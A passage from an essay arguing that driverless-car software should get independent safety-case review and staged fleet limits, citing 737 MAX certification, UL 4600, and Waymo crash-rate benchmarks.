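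A stronger reply is that regulators have no settled test to apply, as the simulator trials showed. An official approving the software in advance would depend heavily on the company's own evidence. This happens in aviation too, where the FAA delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees.

But the lack of a settled test is a poor reason to let the maker pick one, since it can pick a test that the car passes. Under UL 4600, an independent assessor can examine a safety argument without a fixed pass mark. Delay leads to more deaths only if the car is safer than the drivers it replaces, and the driverless mileage reported for Tesla is far too small to show that.

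The conditions on Zoox's exemption offer a workable compromise if regulators apply them to the driving software as well as the vehicle. The maker would submit an assurance case to an independent reviewer, publish as much of it as possible and start with a limited fleet. If 2,500 cars each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover about 11 million miles in a month. They would have about 42 injury crashes at the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, and about 8 at Waymo's own rate. Regulators could therefore identify within weeks a car that drives no better than people, although measuring its death rate would take years. They could raise the limit on fleet size as the evidence improved, and lower it after a major software update until the new version had its own record.
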